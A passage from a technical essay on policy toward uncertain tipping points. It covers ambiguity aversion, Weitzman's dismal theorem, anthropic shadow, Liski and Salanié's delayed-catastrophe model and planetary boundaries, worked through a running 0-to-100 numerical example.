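f⁻¹[(1 − h)f(V₀) + hf(V₁)],

where f is a curve that flattens as its argument rises. This gives the bad outcome extra weight. With a straight line for f, the result is the ordinary average.

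For middle-strength feedbacks, an extreme degree of ambiguity aversion raised the optimal tax by only 6 percent in 2015 and 12 percent in 2050. Peak temperature changed by less than 0.2°C across the whole range tested. The published version, *Ambiguous tipping points* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016), also reports only a small increase in the tax. The method adds a penalty for uncertainty but keeps the same hazard rate, so it does not measure the effect of a wrong prior. Lowering the prior's upper limit to 3°C had a larger effect than ambiguity aversion.

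Ambiguity aversion does not always favour caution either. If a tip is likely and expensive to prevent, an ambiguity-averse planner may prefer to save for the aftermath. The effect also depends on what is uncertain. In the model in KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025), a planner who dislikes not knowing how much damage warming will do should cut emissions more, but one who dislikes not knowing how well the cuts will work should cut them less.

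In the 0-to-100 case, a planner who cannot choose between the flat and the peaked prior might judge each plan by whichever prior gives it the lower average yield. This planner stays at 0 if the loss is 200, but goes to 60, the further of the two stopping levels, if the loss is 40. Going to 60 yields at least 18 on average under both priors, and no other plan guarantees as much.

### Losses with no clear upper limit

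Economists disagree even more about the loss. Cai and colleagues note that 4°C of warming reduces output by 4 percent in Nordhaus's 2007 model and by 50 percent in a later version by Simon Dietz and Nicholas Stern. Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the worst possibilities can dominate the calculation, a result he called the dismal theorem.

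The argument starts from the standard assumption that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people the poorer they are. In the usual formulas, this value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. A limited number of observations cannot establish how widely the possible outcomes are spread, and averaging over the possible spreads produces a fat tail, in which the chance of extreme outcomes shrinks only slowly as they get worse. In Weitzman's model, this chance shrinks more slowly than the value of an extra unit grows. The expected value of one more guaranteed unit of future consumption is therefore infinite, which implies that people today should give up almost anything to secure it.

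In a simplified version of the 0-to-100 case, suppose the loss is at least 10, and the chance that it exceeds any larger amount x is 10/x. Losses between 100 and 1,000 then add about 23 to the expected loss, as do losses between 1,000 and 10,000 and in every tenfold range after that, so the expected loss is infinite. To get a finite figure, the planner has to choose a cap and count every larger loss as equal to it.

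| Cap on the loss | Chance that the loss exceeds the cap | Expected loss | Stopping level, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 33 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 56 | 44 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 79 | 21 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 102 | 0 |

One reply is that losses must be capped, because people cannot lose more than everything they value. With bounded utility, the expected loss is finite, but the cap may still determine the answer, as it does in the table. Weitzman himself related the cap to the value of saving civilisation, and argued that the result would be very sensitive to this number, which nobody knows well.

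Nordhaus objected in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only in the special case where the tail is fat enough and people's aversion to the very worst outcomes has no limit. But people accept small risks of death for ordinary benefits. Taken literally, the theorem would also require almost unlimited spending against other remote dangers, such as asteroid impacts. Nordhaus added that societies can learn as the climate changes and adjust their policies before the worst happens. This last objection is much weaker for a threshold that people cannot recross and may not notice in time.

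Caution can be justified without assuming a fat tail. Cai and colleagues kept extreme shocks out of their model, partly so that very unlikely events would not drive the results. The possibility of a tipping event that destroys about 5 percent of output still doubled the carbon price.

### When a crossing would leave no observers

If a crossing would kill everyone, anyone who studies the past will find that none has happened, however high the risk was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record therefore understates the risk of disasters, such as large asteroid impacts, that would have prevented humans from being here to study it. Critics answer that survival is still evidence about the risk. In an example by the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner who survives a firing squad can reasonably suspect that the marksmen meant to miss, even though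 he could not have considered the question if he had died. Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, also denies that our inability to observe histories without survivors biases estimates of risk.

Both sides can agree that a planner who is alive at level 50 has not crossed a threshold that kills at once, but they disagree about what this implies for the danger ahead. Suppose the planner began with even odds between a threshold somewhere from 0 to 100 and no threshold at all. Under ordinary updating, reaching 50 raises the chance of no threshold to two thirds, and the next unit carries a risk of about 0.67 percent. A planner who thinks survival is not evidence for either theory keeps the even odds and puts the risk at 1 percent. If crossing the threshold causes a loss of 120, the expected loss from the next unit is 0.8 for the planner who updates and 1.2 for the one who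 doesn't, so under the marginal rule only the planner who updates should advance.

### A checklist for reviewers

- List whose losses are included. According to *With the ocean included the social cost of carbon doubles*, an article in Eos, damage to the ocean is large enough to double the estimate. Check the sign as well: many economic studies treat a weaker AMOC as a benefit because it would cool much of the globe, a result that Hansen, Alastrué de Asenjo and colleagues (2026) re-examine in *Assessing the effect of AMOC-induced temperature patterns on the global social cost*.

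- Find the last year that counts. Without new climate policy, the tipping risk in Cai and colleagues' model adds almost nothing to expected damage before 2050, and the effect peaks in the late 2100s. It still raises the damage from a ton emitted in 2005 by 60 percent. An analysis that stops in 2100 would miss most of this.

- Try other discount rates. In a survey of experts that Cai cites, the median was 2 percent a year, but the answers varied widely. A loss a century away counts for 14 percent of its size at a rate of 2 percent and for less than 1 percent at a rate of 5 percent. The choice matters much less if the gains and losses fall in the same years.

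- Change one input at a time until the recommendation changes. Start with the probability just ahead of the current level, then the largest loss considered and the discount rate. If a small change to one of them reverses the decision, ask what evidence supports that number.

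## Deciding when a crossing may already have happened unseen

If the harm from a crossing is delayed, as it is for an ice sheet and may be for an AI system, reaching level 60 without a catastrophe does not prove that the threshold lies above 60. Liski and Salanié study a planner who never observes a crossing, only the catastrophe that follows it after a random delay. After a crossing, the catastrophe has the same chance of arriving each year, and the planner can still limit the loss by turning back before it arrives.

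### Measuring the legacy

There are two ways to get to the present without a catastrophe. The threshold may lie above the highest level so far, Q, which has probability 1 − F(Q). Or a past step may have crossed it and the catastrophe is still on its way. If A is the probability of this second history, the legacy, π, is its share of the total:

π = A / (1 − F(Q) + A).

If catastrophes arrive at a rate α after a crossing, the chance that one is still pending t years later is e^(−αt). For a planner who moved to Q in a single leap t years ago, A is therefore F(Q)e^(−αt).

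Suppose that α is 5 percent a year in the 0-to-100 case, which makes the average delay 20 years, and that the planner leaps from 0 to 60. The legacy immediately rises to 60 percent. After 20 quiet years, A has fallen to 0.6 × 0.37 = 0.22, and the legacy is 0.22/(0.40 + 0.22), or 36 percent.

| Quiet years since the leap to 60 | Legacy | Chance that the next unit crosses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1.0% |
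| 20 | 36% | 1.6% |
| 50 | 11% | 2.2% |
| No limit | 0% | 2.5% |

The last column is the chance that the threshold still lies ahead, 1 − π, times the hazard rate of 1/40. Right after the leap, the planner has learned nothing, so the next unit carries the same 1 percent risk as the first. As quiet years pass, it becomes more likely that the threshold still lies ahead, so the risk of the next unit rises.

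The legacy also depends on how fast the level rose. A planner who climbs to 60 at one unit a year arrives with a legacy of 32 percent instead of 60 percent, because most of the early steps have had decades to show their effects. The legacy falls only with time, so lowering the level does not reduce it. Liski and Salanié show that a planner needs just three facts about the past: the current level, the highest level so far and the legacy.

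### Two fears

As in the marginal rule, a small step x from level Q brings a gain of gx and a chance h(Q)x of losing D, provided that no past step has crossed the threshold. If one has, the new step cannot set off the catastrophe again but may make it worse. The extra loss is D′x, where D′ is the increase in loss per additional unit.

In both cases the harm comes later, so a planner who discounts the future at a rate δ counts only part of it. For a catastrophe that arrives at rate α, the average discount factor is α/(α + δ). The planner should stop where

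g = α/(α + δ) × [(1 − π)h(Q)D + πD′].

The first term in the brackets represents the fear of triggering a catastrophe, and the second represents the fear of worsening one already under way. The legacy determines how much weight each term gets.

In the 0-to-100 case with a fixed loss of 40, D′ is zero. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the discount factor is 5/8, so the loss counts as 25. Without a legacy, the condition 1 = 25/(100 − Q) gives a stopping level of 75, compared with 60 when a crossing is seen immediately. This increase comes entirely from discounting, so a planner who gave future losses full weight would still stop at 60. With a legacy of 40 percent, the condition becomes 1 = 0.6 × 25/(100 − Q), and the stopping level rises to 85.

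A planner who starts from 0 builds up the legacy along the way, at a rate that depends on the pace.

| Pace, units a year | Stopping level | Legacy on stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Very slow | 75 | Near 0% |
| 0.25 | 80 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 85 | 40% |
| 1 | 95 | 79% |
| 2 | None before 100 | 100% |

A planner who can leap should go straight to 100, which gains 100 but guarantees a loss that counts as 25. This is very different from the case where a crossing is visible at once, because a planner who can't see the crossing keeps collecting gains after it. The low stakes also matter, because the same planner should never leave 0 if the loss were 160 or more.

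### When retreat does little to limit the loss

Liski and Salanié organise their results around three levels. The first is the level the planner would choose if no catastrophe were possible. The second, Q_E, is the stopping level for a planner who knows that no past step has crossed the threshold. The third, Q_D, is the best level for a planner who knows that a catastrophe is on its way. Q_E and Q_D are both at or below the first level, but either may be higher than the other.

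Their first theorem covers the case where Q_E is below Q_D, which happens when the loss depends little on the level at the moment of catastrophe. Liski and Salanié's 2020 draft gives the example of an ecosystem that collapses after people take too much from it, where they lose the ecosystem itself however much they have taken. In this case, a planner who starts low should never retreat, and should stop somewhere between Q_E and Q_D. The higher the legacy at that point, the higher the stopping level. If the catastrophe is probably coming and restraint would not soften it, the planner may as well collect the gains until then. Liski and Salanié call this attitude fatalism.

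The planner then stays at the stopping level for good. As quiet years pass and the legacy fades, a further step looks worse than before, and going back would give up gains for little benefit. A planner who stopped at 85 in the example may later become almost certain that 85 is safe, but still has no reason to move in either direction.

Their pandemic example treats the number of infected people as the level. Social distancing reduces both infections and production, and the health system may break down if there are too many infections. In one set of numbers, a breakdown cuts output by 5 percent and doubles the death rate. Without the risk of a breakdown, the planner would accept 300 infections on the model's scale. A planner who knew that a breakdown was coming would aim for 110, and one who knew that none had been triggered yet would stop at 50. Starting from 32, the planner lets infections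 grow as fast as possible and then holds them somewhere between 50 and 110. The planner holds them at a higher level if the starting legacy is higher, for example because infections rose quickly just before planning began, and so accepts more deaths in exchange for production that a breakdown would soon cut anyway.

The carbon-budget example treats cumulative emissions as the level. Each unit of emissions brings a constant benefit, and exceeding an unknown safe budget causes a catastrophe after a delay. If the loss grows only slowly with emissions, the planner emits at the maximum rate up to some finite budget when the legacy is below a critical value, and never stops emitting when it is above that value.

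The 0-to-100 case with a fixed loss has the same structure, except that the activity ends at 100. For a planner at level 60 who can advance by one unit a year, the critical legacy is about 59 percent. A planner who has just jumped to 60 has a legacy slightly above that and should continue to 100. A planner who inherits level 60 with a legacy of 36 percent should stop at 95, and one with a legacy of 11 percent should stop at 92.

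### When retreat limits the loss

The second theorem covers the opposite case, where the loss rises steeply with the level and Q_D is below Q_E. A planner with a high legacy may then do best to retreat, wait to see whether a catastrophe arrives, and return if it does not. The legacy affects how far and how long the planner retreats, but not where the planner ends up. A planner who has never been above Q_E eventually settles at that level, and one who has already been higher returns to the old record and goes no further. The theorem assumes the planner avoids any path that is certain to cross the threshold.

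*Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes* (Liski and Salanié, 2019), an early version of the model, gives a formula for the stopping level when the prior is flat and the loss is proportional to the level. If the loss is 4 times the level, a catastrophe causes a loss of 240 at level 60 and 120 at level 30. A planner without a legacy should then stop at 100/(1 + 5/8 × 4), or about 29. Giving up a unit loses 1, and returning to it later regains 1.

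If a catastrophe is already on its way, a planner at 60 who permanently gives up one unit saves 4, or 2.5 after discounting. Retreating is therefore worthwhile if the legacy, the probability that a catastrophe is on its way, is above 40 percent. Liski and Salanié prove that above this level the planner should retreat at full speed, return at full speed and then stay at the old record.

Their later versions add that a planner with a lower legacy should stay put. This seems too strict, because a temporary retreat can be worthwhile even when a permanent one is not. With a legacy of 30 percent, the chance of a catastrophe in the next year is 1.5 percent. Retreating by one unit for that year saves 0.015 × 4 = 0.06 on average. It loses 0.03 in interest and another 0.015 on average because the planner may never get the unit back. By this calculation, a short retreat is worthwhile at any legacy above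 about 20 percent.

A planner who has just jumped to 60 has a legacy of 60 percent and should retreat under either test. If the level can change by one unit a year, the best path falls to 34 over about 26 years and returns to 60 after about 52 years in total. By then the legacy has fallen to 10 percent. A planner who could move freely would drop to 0 at once, stay there for about 36 years and then return to 60 in one step.

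In the second pandemic example of Liski and Salanié, a breakdown multiplies the death rate by 2.5, and infections continue to grow quickly afterwards. Planning starts at 230 infections, which is also the best level if no breakdown is possible. By their formula, a planner who knew a breakdown was coming would aim for only about 13. With any legacy above zero, the best policy begins with a complete lockdown. If no breakdown occurs, the planner gradually relaxes it and lets infections return to 230. The lockdown lasts longer with a starting legacy of 90 percent than with one of 50 or 10 percent. During Covid-19, people called this pattern "the hammer and the dance", and learning from time without a breakdown is a new reason for it. The example has no vaccine and no lasting immunity, either of which would change the value of waiting.

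Liski and Salanié also suggest that different beliefs about the legacy could explain why Sweden was more lenient during Covid-19 than Finland and Norway. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, argued that nobody could contain the virus and that strict lockdowns would only postpone the inevitable. The other two governments may have thought they could still prevent the worst. By late 2022, immunity in the three countries had converged, and excess deaths over the three years were similar.

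The model fits this story only loosely. If the first theorem applies, a lower legacy leads the planner to halt the growth of infections earlier, but not to reduce them. In the second theorem, the planner reduces infections in response to a high legacy. Different legacies and the same priorities therefore do not fully explain the two policies.

### Older models as special cases

The stopping condition connects two older groups of models. If the delay falls to zero, the discount factor becomes 1, the legacy is always zero, and the condition becomes the marginal rule, which is Tsur and Zemel's unknown-threshold approach.

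At the other extreme, the legacy is always 1, and the planner's only remaining fear is of making things worse. Liski and Salanié interpret hazard-rate models this way. In these models, the trigger is random, a catastrophe is bound to happen eventually, and the planner learns nothing from surviving for a long time.

*Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2010) shows that the optimal policy in such models can involve either caution or haste. It considers a manager who harvests a renewable resource, such as fish, under the threat of a sudden change.

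| | Fixed yearly risk | Risk that falls as the stock grows |
|---|---|---|
| The stock collapses | More harvesting | Could go either way |
| The stock survives but grows more slowly | No change | Less harvesting |

A fixed risk of collapse works like a higher discount rate, because fish left in the water may not be there next year. Suppose the stock grows by s(1 − s) a year, where s is its size as a share of the most the waters can hold. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the manager should keep the stock at 47.5 percent of that maximum. Adding a 5 percent yearly risk of collapse lowers this target to 45 percent. If the fish survive the change and a larger stock makes the change less likely, the manager should instead fish less. De Zeeuw and Zemel likewise find in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control* that the risk of a sudden jump in pollution damage calls for precaution.

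The hazard-rate models are not quite a special case of Liski and Salanié's model, because in many of them the manager can make the catastrophe less likely in any given year by improving the state of the system. Liski and Salanié's planner can reduce the damage but cannot postpone the catastrophe, since its arrival rate never changes after a crossing. However, Polasky and colleagues acknowledge that their approach leaves out learning about the risk from experience.

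### A planner who can slow down but not retreat

Louise Guillouët and David Martimort developed a related model in *Acting in the Darkness*. Their planner chooses how fast to advance and cannot go back. Crossing the threshold raises the yearly risk of a catastrophe from zero to a fixed rate, and the catastrophe ends all further benefits. Again, the planner sees only the catastrophe, not the crossing. Benefits rise with speed up to a certain pace, which the planner would choose if the future did not matter. Three effects explain how far the best pace departs from that pace.

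- The irreversibility effect slows the planner down while the threshold may still lie ahead, because every step brings the crossing closer and no later step can undo it.

- The pseudo-learning effect slows the planner further after a period without a catastrophe. Survival suggests that the threshold lies ahead, so there is more left to protect.

- The end-of-support effect speeds the planner up near the highest level at which the threshold could lie. By then the planner is almost sure of having crossed it, and restraint no longer achieves anything.

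In their numerical example, the threshold has a 90 percent chance of being at 0 and is otherwise at 10. The unrestrained pace is 2, the discount rate is 1 percent and the arrival rate after a crossing is 1. A planner who knows the threshold is at 10 starts at a pace of 0.59 and reaches it after 24.7 units of time. A planner who thinks the crossing has probably already happened starts at 1.85.

Because the arrival rate is so high, survival quickly lowers the probability of an early crossing, from 90 percent to about 6 percent after 4.9 units of time. At that point the uncertain planner becomes the slower of the two, but its fast start still brings it to level 10 earlier, after 18.3 units. The end-of-support effect raises the final pace by only about one part in 200,000 in this example.

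Being unable to see a crossing affects the planner's pace much more if the threshold could lie anywhere in a range. Just before the top of the range, a planner who cannot tell whether a crossing has happened moves at almost the unrestrained pace. With the same discount and arrival rates, a planner who would see a crossing at once, and has not seen one, moves at only about a tenth of the unrestrained pace, because the threshold must lie in the short stretch that remains.

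In the model, a planner has reason to move slowly if the threshold is close ahead, but quickly if it has probably already been passed. In the two-point example, a planner who thinks that the threshold probably lies behind starts fast. But Guillouët and Martimort also show that, under some technical conditions, a slightly higher hazard rate at every level makes a planner who is just setting out start more slowly.

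### What the fatalistic result needs

The claim that a planner should go further because a catastrophe may already be under way is easy to misuse. In their 2019 abstract, Liski and Salanié concluded the opposite, that a planner should be cautious after a rapid past rise and advance less in total. By 2020, their answer depended on how the loss varies with the level. The fatalistic claim requires at least the following assumptions.

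**Restraint does not reduce the loss.** In the 0-to-100 case with a 3 percent discount rate, a planner who is certain of having crossed should go on only if each unit adds less than 1.6 to the loss, because any larger harm, discounted by a factor of 5/8, exceeds the gain of 1. Liski and Salanié suggest that a belief in having crossed critical thresholds could rationalise continued carbon emissions, but this does not follow if more warming makes the eventual damage much worse. Their 2020 draft gives a reason why it might: a cooler climate may prevent a collapsing ice sheet from setting off a cascade of related events.

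**Fatalism relies on the assumption that restraint does not delay the catastrophe.** If a higher level makes the catastrophe arrive sooner, fatalism can fail even when the loss is fixed. Raising the arrival rate from 5 to 6 percent a year increases the discounted value of a loss of 40 from 25 to 26.7. If one more unit had this effect, the increase of 1.7 would exceed the unit's gain of 1, and a planner certain that the threshold had been crossed should stop.

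These models have only one threshold, so once the planner has crossed it, there is no other to avoid. In a system with several tipping points, like those in Cai's climate models, having crossed the first is no reason to risk crossing the second.

Liski and Salanié assume a constant arrival rate to keep the model manageable, which makes quiet years informative at a steady rate. If every catastrophe instead took exactly 50 years to arrive, the legacy after a leap to 60 would stay at 60 percent for 50 years and then drop to zero. A planner who used the constant rate would think the legacy had fallen to 36 percent after 20 years, when it was still 60 percent. This also matters for retreat, because the planner in the second theorem uses the legacy to decide when to return.

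**In both models, the planner can learn only from whether the catastrophe has happened.** Guillouët and Martimort expect that better evidence of a past crossing would make their planner bolder. But their planner cannot reverse a crossing or soften its effects. If early detection made a repair possible, it could be worth pausing to find out whether a crossing had happened.

**The legacy estimate is honest.** A high legacy strengthens the case for continuing, and the person making that case may have created the legacy by advancing quickly. In the 0-to-100 case, a planner who moves at half a unit a year should stop at 85, while one who moves at two units a year should not stop at all. A reviewer who accepts the second planner's legacy as a reason to continue rewards the earlier haste, though the calculation may still be correct for the next step, given the loss of 40. Examining the pace before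 the advance begins avoids this, because the legacy is still zero and the reviewer can question whether 40 is the right figure for the loss.

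## Setting a fixed limit when the odds are unknown

The marginal rule is only as good as its estimates of the hazard rate and the loss. Scientists who distrust those estimates often propose a fixed limit instead. Rockström, Steffen and colleagues (2009), in *Planetary Boundaries*, named nine processes that help keep the Earth in the stable state of the past 10,000 years, and proposed limits for seven of them. They call the region within the limits a safe operating space. Their procedure has three steps:

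1. Choose a control variable, a measurable quantity that represents the pressure on the system. It corresponds to the level.
2. Estimate the range in which the threshold may lie. The width of this range reflects gaps in knowledge about the threshold, about feedbacks, and about how long the control variable can stay too high before the system tips.
3. Place the safe boundary at the cautious end of the range.

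The procedure does not require odds for where the threshold lies within the range, or an estimate of the loss from crossing it. Rockström and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a safe distance is a value judgement about risk. They also assume, for each boundary, that people stay within all the others.

### The climate boundary

For climate change, one control variable is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, which was about 280 parts per million (ppm) before the industrial revolution. Evidence from the distant past suggests that the planet was largely free of ice until the concentration fell to about 450 ppm, give or take 100. Rockström and colleagues therefore put the danger range at 350 to 550 ppm and the boundary at 350. The concentration was already about 387 ppm in 2009.

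The 2015 update narrowed the range to 350–450 ppm, according to a table from the news service idw, but left the boundary at 350 because the lower end had not moved. The narrower range would have changed the result of the marginal rule. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the range, halving the range doubles the chance that it lies in the first ppm above 350, from 0.5 to 1 percent.

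Thompson (2026) reports in *9 ‘boundaries’ keep Earth livable. We’ve breached 7 of them* that the concentration had reached 426 ppm by 2026. That is 38 percent of the way through the original range and 76 percent of the way through the narrower one.

The second control variable is the extra energy that human activity traps at the Earth's surface, in watts per square metre. Its boundary is 1 and its range ends at 1.5, but it had already reached 2.3 in 2015. This probably explains why the latest assessment puts climate change in the high-risk zone even though carbon dioxide is still below 450 ppm.

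That assessment, PIK's *Planetary Health Check* (2026), comes from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and counts seven of the nine boundaries as crossed. Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, lists them:

| Position in 2026 | Processes |
|---|---|
| High risk | Climate change, loss of biodiversity, nitrogen and phosphorus flows, synthetic chemicals and other novel substances |
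| Increasing risk | Land use, freshwater, ocean acidification |
| Within the boundary | Aerosols, the ozone layer |

The number of crossed boundaries rose from three in 2009 to four in 2015 and six in 2023. Part of the increase comes from better coverage, because Rockström and colleagues could not yet set limits for chemical pollution or aerosols in 2009. Crossing a boundary raises the risk of a catastrophe but does not mean one has begun. Katherine Richardson, who led the 2023 assessment, compares it to high blood pressure, which makes a heart attack more likely but does not guarantee one.

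### Older ways of setting a limit

The economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed the safe minimum standard in 1952. According to Margolis and Nævdal's *Safe Minimum Standards in Dynamic Resource Problems* (working paper 2004, journal article 2008), he had in mind resources that people can use more or less heavily without trouble until the resource enters a critical zone, where collapse becomes possible. The standard limits use to keep the resource out of that zone. For an endangered species, it might consist of a minimum breeding population, a minimum area of habitat and a maximum amount of human activity there. In *Safe Minimum Standard (SMS)*, Nævdal (2013) gives the general rule as dividing the possible actions into risky and non-risky ones and choosing only from the non-risky ones.

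Richard Bishop defended the standard in 1978 with the minimax principle, which is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The principle does not require probabilities, but in the 0-to-100 case it forbids even the first unit, whether crossing the threshold causes a loss of 1,000 or 1. Bishop later allowed managers to abandon the standard if its cost was "intolerably high", but he gave no test for deciding when it was.

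The tolerable windows approach dates from the 1990s, when a German government advisory council applied it to climate policy. The analyst lists the outcomes people would refuse to accept, which can include excessive costs from cutting emissions as well as damage from warming, then finds every course of action that avoids them all. In the 0-to-100 case, suppose people accept at most a 5 percent chance of a crossing and need at least 3 units of benefit. The window then runs from level 3 to level 5. If they need 10 units, the window is empty, and they have to relax one of their demands.

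Viability theory, developed by the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin, studies whether a system can stay within its limits forever. The viability kernel is the set of states from which at least one course of action never breaks any constraint. *On the set of robust sustainable thresholds* (Gajardo, 2021) gives an example of such constraints from fisheries, where managers may want to keep the spawning stock above a precautionary threshold and also guarantee a minimum catch.

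Suppose, as in the earlier fishing example, that the stock grows by s(1 − s) a year. The manager must keep it above 0.1 and allow a catch of at least 0.16 a year. A stock of 0.15 is above the limit, but it grows by only about 0.13 a year, so the required catch gradually reduces it below 0.1. At a stock of 0.2, growth exactly replaces the catch. The viability kernel therefore starts at 0.2, twice the stated limit. The stock can never grow by more than 0.25 a year, so if the required catch were higher than that, no starting stock would be viable.

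The same problem arises when an activity has momentum. Suppose a planner at level 15 has a limit of 20, will advance by 3 units next year, and can slow down by only 1 unit a year. The planner is still within the limit but, even slowing as fast as possible, will advance by 3, 2 and then 1 units and end up at 21.

### Comparison with the marginal rule

In the 0-to-100 case, one cautious choice is to set the boundary at level 5, the 5th percentile of the prior. The marginal rule stops at 100 − D, where D is the loss from a crossing, so this boundary is optimal only if that loss is 95.

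| Loss D | Best stopping level | Average result there | Average result of stopping at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 18 | 2.9 |
| 80 | 20 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 95 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | −5.1 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | −45.1 |

Stopping at the 5th percentile gives up most of what the activity could yield if the loss is small, and it isn't cautious enough if the loss is very large, because a 5 percent chance of losing 1,000 is far worse than never starting. A percentile limits only probability, and the same percentile can imply quite different losses. Under the peaked prior from the earlier comparison, the 5th percentile is at about 16, where the hazard rate is 0.67 percent per unit, and stopping there is optimal if the loss is 150. A reviewer can find the loss implied by any proposed limit by dividing the gain from one more unit by the hazard rate at that limit, and then judge whether that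 loss is plausible.

Barfuss, Donges and colleagues compare the two approaches in a simple model in *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe* (2018). The environment is either prosperous or degraded. While it is prosperous, the planner can put low pressure on it for a modest reward with no risk, or high pressure for a larger reward with a chance of collapse. A degraded environment yields no reward but may recover. A policy is safe if it never leads to the degraded state, and sustainable if every state it leads to has an acceptable long-run value.

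For example, suppose high pressure gives twice the reward of low pressure, and a degraded environment has a 20 percent chance of recovering at each step. A planner who gives the future full weight should choose high pressure as long as the chance of collapse is below about 14 percent per step. A planner who ignores the future should accept a chance of up to 50 percent. By the definition above, high pressure is unsafe in both cases, however small the risk. Low pressure is always safe, but it is not sustainable if its reward is less than people need.

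The optimisation, sustainability and safety rules lead to the same policy in about 45 percent of the model's parameter combinations. The most common disagreement is that high pressure is optimal but neither sustainable nor safe. Both results depend on treating all parameter values as equally likely, and there is no reason to expect that they are in real environments.

### When an optimiser would adopt the standard

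Margolis and Nævdal looked for conditions under which a planner who simply maximises welfare would adopt a safe minimum standard. Their model has a "risk threshold", which differs from the threshold in the rest of this discussion. A catastrophe is possible only above the risk threshold, and the yearly risk grows with the distance past it.

Consider a pollutant at exactly this point. Write m for the benefit of releasing one more unit, λ for the yearly risk that each unit above the risk threshold adds at first, δ for the discount rate and k for the share of the pollutant that decays each year. The extra risk from one unit fades as the unit decays, so its discounted total is λ/(δ + k). The planner should hold the level at the risk threshold if

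λD/(δ + k) ≥ m.

This is the marginal rule applied at the point where the risk begins. If each unit adds 1 percentage point to the yearly risk, and the discount and decay rates are both 5 percent, one more unit adds 10 percentage points of discounted risk. If the loss is 40, that unit adds 4 to the expected loss, so the planner should keep to the standard unless the unit is worth more than 4.

The condition requires little information. A planner who knows only that the loss is at least 40 and that the risk rises by at least 1 percentage point per unit can justify the standard if m is below 4. Finding the best policy beyond the standard would require the actual figures. The condition also defines Bishop's "intolerably high" as the cost of restraint at which the standard stops being worthwhile.

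The result depends on the risk rising steeply from the start. If λ is zero, so that the first small excess adds almost no risk, the planner should go a little past the standard, however large the loss. Similarly, in the earlier comparison of flat and peaked priors with a loss of 200, only the planner with the peaked prior, whose hazard rate starts at zero, leaves level 0.

Margolis and Nævdal suggest that their results also apply when nobody knows where the risk begins, with the standard set at the lowest possible location. That seems to require more assumptions than they state. If the possible locations are spread evenly over a range, a planner just above the bottom of the range has probably not reached the risky region, and faces only a slight risk even if it has. The average risk therefore has zero slope at the bottom of the range, and by their own test the planner should go somewhat past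 that point. The argument for stopping exactly at the bottom is stronger when crossing the threshold makes the catastrophe certain, as in the 0-to-100 case with the flat prior.

### Objections to fixed limits

In *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making* (Pannell Discussions), the environmental economist David Pannell argues that when a threshold's location is uncertain, expected damage rises smoothly, so there is no single point at which policy should change suddenly. If a manager knows that disaster strikes at 0.5, preventing a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 avoids a certain disaster. If 0.5 is only the best guess, the same restraint might reduce the chance of disaster by just 4 percentage points.

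Thomas Brinsmead, a reader, replied that if the loss is ten or more times the benefits at stake, the best policy is to stay well back from where the threshold might be. Pannell agreed that a larger loss means staying further back, but pointed out that the larger loss only makes the slope steeper. He also doubted that losses often outweigh the costs of environmental projects by so much. When he gave bad outcomes extra weight in his own example, the best intensity of management rose only from 0.75 to 0.8.

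Pannell's objection is strongest against a limit set at the best guess of the threshold's location. Planetary boundaries are set at the lower end of the uncertainty range, where the risk starts, and that point can be special if the hazard rate jumps there. Diekert notes that uncertainty may lead to a safe minimum standard or to less precaution, depending on how the cost of control compares with the reduction in risk.

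Some boundaries may not correspond to any threshold. Montoya, Donohue and Pimm (2018), in *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity*, find no evidence that ecosystems fail once biodiversity drops below a certain amount. They note that the settlement of Hawaii about 1,500 years ago wiped out so many species that the global extinction rate would have been exceptional for decades, and they see no reason why this should have caused a global collapse. They also worry that a safe limit encourages people to treat any damage within it as harmless.

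Rockström, Richardson and Steffen replied in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework* (2017) that they had never claimed biodiversity has a global tipping point, and that they assume most of the nine processes have none. In their view, a boundary marks a safe distance from danger, whether or not the danger is a threshold. Montoya and colleagues answered in *Why a Planetary Boundary, If It Is Not Planetary* that this leaves the meaning of a boundary undefined.

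The 2009 paper supports Rockström's account of what he and his colleagues claimed, since it treats biodiversity loss as a slow process and describes the position of its boundary as highly uncertain. But this defence weakens the case for using the boundary as a stopping rule. Without a threshold, going slightly past the limit does only slightly more harm, and the limit reflects a judgment about how much gradual damage is too much. The range of uncertainty can also be very wide. One 2015 biodiversity boundary required species to keep 90 percent of their natural abundance on average, with a range from 90 down to 30 percent.

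Montoya and colleagues are right that a limit can give a false sense of safety. In the 0-to-100 case, a planner at level 4 is within a boundary of 5, but the next unit still carries a risk of about 1 percent. Rockström and his co-authors reply that the same complaint applies to the targets Montoya and colleagues prefer, such as protecting 17 percent of the world's land.

Economists' most common objection is that a fixed limit ignores the cost of stopping. Rockström and colleagues answer that thresholds exist whatever people want or can afford. That is true, but how far people stay from a threshold depends on what they are willing to give up. The tolerable windows approach includes excessive cost among the outcomes to avoid. Bryan Norton and Michael Toman propose using ordinary cost-benefit analysis for most decisions and fixed limits for those where irreversible harm or injustice matters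 most.

### Limits as commitments

The strongest practical argument for a fixed limit is that outsiders can check it. A reviewer can tell whether a planner has passed level 5 just by measuring the level, but to check whether the planner has followed the marginal rule, the reviewer must also agree with the planner about the prior, the gain and the loss. A planner who wants to continue has an incentive to produce favourable estimates, such as a low figure for the loss. A limit set in advance removes this incentive, provided that nobody can use such estimates to revise it.

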